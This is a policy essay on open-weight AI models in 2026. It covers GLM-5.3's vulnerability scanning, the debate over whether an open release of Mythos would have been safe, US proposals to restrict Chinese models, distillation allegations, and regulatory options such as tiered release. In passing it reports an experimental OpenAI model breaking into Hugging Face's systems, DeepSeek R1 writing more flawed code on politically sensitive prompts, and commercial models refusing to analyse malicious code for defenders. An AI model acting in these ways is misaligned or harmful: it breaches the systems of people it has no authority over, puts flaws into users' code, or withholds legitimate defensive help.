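Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 together with OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. The company said it had already found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that 1,097 of them were of medium to high severity. They were in operating systems, browsers and network software, and some were about 40 years old.

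The significance of this number depends on how many of the flaws are real. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) says that the researchers behind CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, recorded 759 crashes but confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws after checking by hand. In Glasswing's open-source work, people confirmed about nine out of ten of the serious flaws they checked. The share of Z.ai's flaws that are real could be anywhere between those extremes, and finding a real flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it.

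Access is the clearer advantage for defenders. A hospital or town council that Anthropic would never have chosen as a partner can run GLM-5.3 on its own code without sending that code to anyone. It is not known whether many have done so, and most lack the staff to repair the flaws they would find.

Joshua Saxe expects criminals to benefit from private use as well. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written about the previous model, he argues that no single task holds most cybercriminals back. They have to break in, stay hidden, move through the network and collect the money, and an AI agent that nobody monitors could help with several of these steps. If he is right, tests that measure only exploits leave out much of the danger. The effect would also be gradual and hard to notice, because ordinary gangs would just be working faster.

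### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

On 6 October, a little over a month after Z.ai published the weights, Lambert argued from the lack of disasters that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model in April. He would have expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. People who warned about open models had in effect made a testable prediction, and he thought it was proving false.

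Lambert has helped build open models at the Allen Institute for AI and has long opposed what he sees as scaremongering about them. He had been more cautious in April, when he wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that an open model as capable as Mythos was a more nuanced case than earlier alarms. His reason was that the threat to computer systems was less hypothetical than the biological risks people discussed in the days of GPT-4.

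His October claim drew steady criticism. Some critics said the AI safety community had never predicted a true disaster, and he responded by collecting statements from April in which people had used such words. On 30 October, after the wave of disclosures and the Binance news, he wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He admitted that he was not a security expert and that he should have said what he meant by "fine". He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it worked, and he credited those who had soberly described this as a new period of instability. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work very hard and public infrastructure failing, and had seen only the former.

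He also used Epoch's experiment in his defence, arguing that a Firefox exploit is one step in a longer process, since the attacker must still get people to visit the page and then profit from what it steals. He was right, and this is a good reason not to treat benchmark scores as forecasts of damage. He was less convincing when he described the strain on emergency responders as the system working, because strained responders, though still coping, have less capacity left for the next wave.

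A more basic difficulty is that Lambert's claim was about April and GLM-5.3 arrived in August. The delay matters if defenders used those months to repair flaws. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws and an attacker's model finds each one independently with a probability of one half. The attacker gets in 99.9 per cent of the time if defenders have repaired none of the flaws, and 50 per cent of the time if they have repaired nine. A calm September after months of repairs would therefore be weak evidence about what a release in April would have done.

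This reply depends on Glasswing having achieved a great deal. In late May, few of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers had a known repair. If repairs remained that slow, defences were not much better in August than in April, and the calm supports Lambert after all. Figures on how many of the 10,000 flaws found by Glasswing's partners were fixed by the end of August would do much to settle the matter.

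### How long a quiet period must last

Lambert's first judgement rested on about 40 days of evidence, which can prove little, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose a pessimist expects two attacks a year that overwhelm a country's responders, and an optimist expects one every ten years. Someone who initially thinks each is equally likely to be right should move towards the optimist as time passes without such an attack. If these attacks occur at random at a rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt). After t years without one, the odds in favour of the pessimist are therefore multiplied by e^(−1.9t).

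This assumes that every such attack would be recognised as the work of an open model. If investigators recognised only one in five, the pessimist would predict 0.4 recognised attacks a year and the optimist 0.02. The odds would then shrink much more slowly, by a factor of e^(−0.38t).

| Quiet time since the release | Probability that the pessimist is right, if every attack is recognised | If one in five is recognised |
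|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 45% | 49% |
| 100 days | 37% | 47% |
| 1 year | 13% | 41% |
| 2 years | 2% | 32% |
| 5 years | Almost 0 | 13% |

Even if there had been no attacks in the roughly 100 days between GLM-5.3's release and early December, that would have been weak evidence against the warnings. The evidence would be even weaker if attackers need months to learn a new tool, because few attacks would be expected so soon. A year without a major attack would be substantial evidence, but only if investigators were good at tracing attacks to particular models, and they usually aren't when the weights are open.

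Newer models will probably also interfere with the test before a year has passed. Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and early benchmark results suggested that it might be better at hacking than GLM-5.3. A disaster in 2027 might come from that model or a later one, in which case it would not be evidence about whether GLM-5.3 was safe to release. A 2027 without a disaster would be just as hard to interpret, because defences will have changed too.

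By the same calculation, pessimists who confidently expected an open Mythos to cause a catastrophe every month should also have changed their minds by now. If catastrophes happened at an average of twelve a year, the chance of none in 100 days would be less than 4 per cent. The autumn of 2026 is therefore fairly good evidence against immediate and repeated catastrophes, but weak evidence about rare ones.

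Rare events matter most in terrorism, where some researchers have written down in advance what they expect. In October, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026). In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and try to work out what led to it. The paper examines mistakes that AI developers, the companies that distribute models, and governments might make before a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It describes two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

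Predictions of this kind make it harder for people to explain an attack afterwards in whatever way suits their position. To check them, investigators would have to establish which model the attackers used, how they got it and whether anyone had altered it. Predictions about how an attack will happen also can't be proved wrong in years without one. Testing the April warnings would instead require a forecast with an amount of damage and a date, and the people who spoke of disaster and chaos gave neither.

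## July to December 2026: Whether to restrict open weights

A month before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, another Chinese model had led American officials to consider restricting open weights. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Froman, the council's president, that K3 was probably the best open-weight model. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that the launch added to a sell-off in technology shares. Within three days Moonshot ran out of computing power and had to stop taking new subscribers, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

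Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. They found its cyber skills well below those of the leading models. The alarm in Washington was at least as much about competition as about misuse.

### A ban that officials considered and shelved

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had encouraged open models and said they had geostrategic value. Even then, some officials wanted to restrict Chinese ones. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several plans from that year. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for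 any breach. Colleagues who feared for innovation stopped all the plans, but some of those colleagues had since left, and Kimi K3 revived the ideas.

The *New York Times* reported that the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating sanctions, a blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. They backed off for the time being after protests from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

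### The letter and what its signatories sell

The protests included Nvidia's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by 25 companies and other organisations. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions", widen access to computing power, and pay for shared datasets and testing tools.

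Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* said that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, though Microsoft's cloud business resells OpenAI's models. Google and OpenAI signed a few days later. The August copy on Microsoft's website has more than 200 names, but Anthropic's is not among them.

| Company | What it mainly sells | What open weights do to that business |
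|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | Every additional model creates demand for chips |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Software, cloud computing and retail | Customers rent machines to run open models |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing and closed models | They help its cloud business and compete with its models |
| Mistral, Reflection AI | Models, many of them open, and related services | Restrictions could remove their main product |
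| DoorDash | Food delivery | Cheap models lower its costs |
| OpenAI | Access to closed models | They compete with it, though it has also released some |
| Anthropic (did not sign) | Access to closed models | They compete with it, and it has released none |

Nearly everyone in the dispute therefore stood to gain from the position they took, and OpenAI's signature is particularly weak evidence of conviction. Scientific American reports that days earlier OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had written that a world dominated by open weights could become "a dystopian hellscape". According to the *Times*, both OpenAI and Anthropic had urged the government to restrict Chinese rivals. Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban on open weights. Both accounts can be true, since many restrictions stop short of a ban.

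### Amodei's alternative and Masnick's objection

On 27 July, Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's position in a post on the company's website. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He thinks it makes no difference whether such a model is open, and that the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the Chinese army. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have dangerous aims. He thinks open weights add to this second risk. But he argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither fear, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

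He proposed three other measures. The United States should stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, and should crack down on smuggling. It should act against industrial-scale distillation. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release, with weaker models exempt. He also rejected the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as his example.

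In Techdirt (2026), Mike Masnick, the technology site's founder, accused Amodei of opposing a ban on open weights while wanting to ban "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". He objected mainly to punishing distillation. If tests catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, he argued, then the punishment adds nothing to safety and only protects companies such as Anthropic from cheaper competitors. He also expected mandatory testing to turn into paperwork that only the largest companies can afford. He mostly did not contest chip controls, since they predate the dispute.

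Masnick has a good point about misuse, but his argument overlooks Amodei's first fear. A test before release can't detect a model that a government trains in secret, while making its training harder might still help. The three measures also wouldn't amount to a ban for everyone, because a developer with its own chips and data could pass the tests and publish. But if a Chinese developer relies on American chips and American models' answers, the measures could do more than a ban on domestic use to keep it from producing a strong open model, which Amodei sees as a benefit and Masnick as a harm.

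### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable to build Kimi K3. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration accepted ordinary distillation, which makes smaller and cheaper models, but called it theft to copy models covertly through fraudulent accounts. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions.

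Kratsios published no evidence. According to Notebookcheck, a Moonshot employee pointed out that Fable had become public on 1 July, which left only about two weeks to copy it and train so large a model.

This defence is weaker than it sounds. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. Some people must therefore have had access to Fable before 1 July. Distillation also doesn't require training a model from scratch, because a developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model on another model's answers. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples when it distilled R1. Collecting that many in two weeks takes about 40 requests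 a minute, which is easy to spread over many accounts.

None of this shows that Moonshot did it. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's. GZERO Media says Moonshot denied the accusation, while Notebookcheck says it neither confirmed nor denied it. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that the US government had blacklisted nobody over distillation by mid-October.

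Companies can make distillation harder themselves. Zhou reports that Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told PBS that unauthorised distillation was very hard to find among legitimate requests. These limits also work only on closed models, because once a strong model is available to download, other developers can distil it on their own machines, where nobody can count their requests.

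### What other measures could achieve

American law can force an American company to switch off a hosted model within days, as happened with Fable in June, but it can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model's weights online. Each proposal therefore has to target something other than the weights, such as the people who use the model, the machines that run it or the resources used to make the next one.

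**A ban on domestic use** would do least against attackers. In late September and early October somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Banning American businesses from using such models would hardly have hindered that attacker. The Entity List may also achieve less than its supporters hope, because it mainly restricts what Americans may export to a company. Z.ai was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3, and the American programming tools Cursor and Windsurf have used its models.

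A ban could also deprive defenders of useful tools. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that when an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate because commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

The better reason to limit the use of Chinese models is that they may be unsafe for their users. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when prompts mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The House committee compares Chinese models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American networks. A model may be harder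 to remove, since a supplier can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committee recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and requiring lists of the models inside a product. Such narrow limits could protect a power company without stopping a start-up from using a cheap model.

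**Testing before release** is useful even when nobody can forbid the release. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on its own servers for eleven days before it published the weights, and AISI and CAISI tested the model during that time. They could warn defenders, though they had no power to delay Moonshot. Governments also need to publish what they find. According to Just Security, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Just Security estimates that regular evaluations would cost 60 million dollars a year.

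Tech Policy Press accepts that banning open models would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk. The White House has written a framework for testing models before release but doesn't plan to publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework is not to be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. Compulsory tests would bind American developers, but Amodei admits that testing has to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree.

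**Chip controls** can affect foreign models by limiting the computing power available to train them. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a developer that loses half its computing power has to wait log 2 / log 3 years, or about seven and a half months, to reach the same capability. Open models have recently been four to seven months behind on hacking, so this delay could more than double the time defenders have. The calculation assumes that the developer can't make up the loss by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or distilling.

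Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot used chips in Thailand. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department tried to close such routes in November with a rule that restricts sales to independent data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* suggests that pressure on chips and distillation was already hurting Chinese developers by late November. It is too early to see an effect in their models.

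**Duties on hosts** would apply to companies that distribute models or rent out the machines to run them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often the best placed to act. Many do little. Just Security notes that Microsoft says in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open ones, and leaves safety testing to the customer. The Commerce Department could go further and forbid American companies to host particular models. It used the same powers in 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky.

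Hosting rules work best for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, which few people can run without renting chips. The rules would stop some criminals who need a convenient American service, but others could use a host in a country with weaker rules, download the model from a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or buy their own server.

**An agreement between the United States and China** is the only one of these measures that could directly stop the two countries' developers from publishing a dangerous model. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible, since China would suffer from an epidemic too. A forbidden release would be easy to detect, unlike a secret weapons programme, but by then it would be too late to withdraw the weights. The two governments would also have to agree on which capabilities are too dangerous, and other countries' developers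 would still be free to publish.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI safety in September. Xi has promoted China's open models as a fairer alternative to closed American ones, so if he agreed to restrict them, he would lose some influence as well as reduce a risk. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that American efforts to restrict access can stop capable models from spreading. "What's the alternative?" he asked Hall. That question is harder to answer for general programming skill, which everyone wants, than for knowledge of how to make a virus more deadly.

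### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some of its requirements. Developers need not prepare the documentation that developers of closed models must prepare for regulators and for companies building on their models, provided that their licence lets people freely use, change and share the model and that they publish its weights and basic technical information. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Kimi K3 might not qualify for the exemption, because its licence requires companies that sell access to models and have revenue above 20 million dollars a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot.

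The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can add other models. Whether the model is open or closed, its developer must then test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A fixed threshold becomes less accurate as training gets more efficient. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek's V3 fell well below the threshold despite being more capable than the original GPT-4, which exceeded it. The rules apply to foreign developers who offer models in the EU, and the Commission can fine them or order them to withdraw a model from that market.

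China may soon have more control over new Chinese models than any foreign government has. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and that licensing would be simplified for open-source exports. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

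The exemption covers Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 because anyone can already download them, so the rules matter mainly for models that have not yet been released. If publishing weights abroad counts as an export and officials examine each application, Beijing could delay the release of a model that American law cannot restrict, but little will change if officials approve every application automatically.

No US federal law specifically restricts the release of open weights. In 2024 the NTIA advised monitoring them without restricting them, and that has in effect remained the policy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for advanced models, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

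| Proposal | How it would work |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations evaluate models, and developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies, and models must meet safety standards |

Approval before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because regulators cannot stop the weights from spreading after release. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If open models stay as close behind closed ones as they are now, they will by then match much of what the closed laboratories achieve in the coming year. All three proposals would also mainly affect American developers. Another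 essay in Just Security warns that shutting down open-weight development in America would probably just send users to Chinese models. In September Congress advanced a bill that takes the opposite approach, promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### Release in tiers

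Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Beyond the Binary* recommends a tiered approach, in which the evidence about a model's safety determines how openly its developer releases it. Their *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that technical safeguards, better-prepared societies and new standards could make openness safer. The *Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* of the same year also divides access into levels.

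| Tier | Who gets the model | What evidence would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone can download it | Even a copy trained for harm adds little to what people could do before |
| Delayed | Hosted users first, everyone later | The model finds weaknesses that defenders can repair, and they are installing the repairs |
| Hosted | Users of the developer's own service | Safeguards work on the service, but people can remove them from the weights |
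| Restricted | Organisations that the developer or a regulator has checked | Safeguards fail even on the service, or nobody has a remedy for the harm |

The first row requires a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, comparing the model with both a fixed baseline and the latest rival model. To move from the second tier to the first, a developer would need to know how many affected machines have been patched, which is harder to measure than the number of flaws the model has found. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was a short version of the second tier, but it ended on a set date rather than when defenders were ready.

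Only a hosted model can move down the table later, which is a reason to begin cautiously if the tests are good. Suppose a model would bring 10 units of benefit a month for the next two years, but has a 5 per cent chance of causing 1,000 units of harm if released. Immediate release is worth 240 − 50, or 190 units on average. If the developer first spends three months on a test that catches every dangerous model, the average rises to 0.95 × 210, or about 200. If the test catches only half of them, the average is about 180, which is worse than releasing immediately. In this example, the test must catch about three-quarters of dangerous models to justify the delay. The misleading first run in Japan's tests of GLM-5.3 suggests that this standard is not easy to meet.

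Someone also has to enforce the tiers. If each developer decides for itself, the one with the loosest standards determines what everyone can download. A regulator will sometimes have to judge a model whose foreign equivalent is already public. It could reasonably allow a late release that adds nothing new but still hold back the first model with a dangerous capability, because doing so can give defenders months to prepare before a rival catches up.
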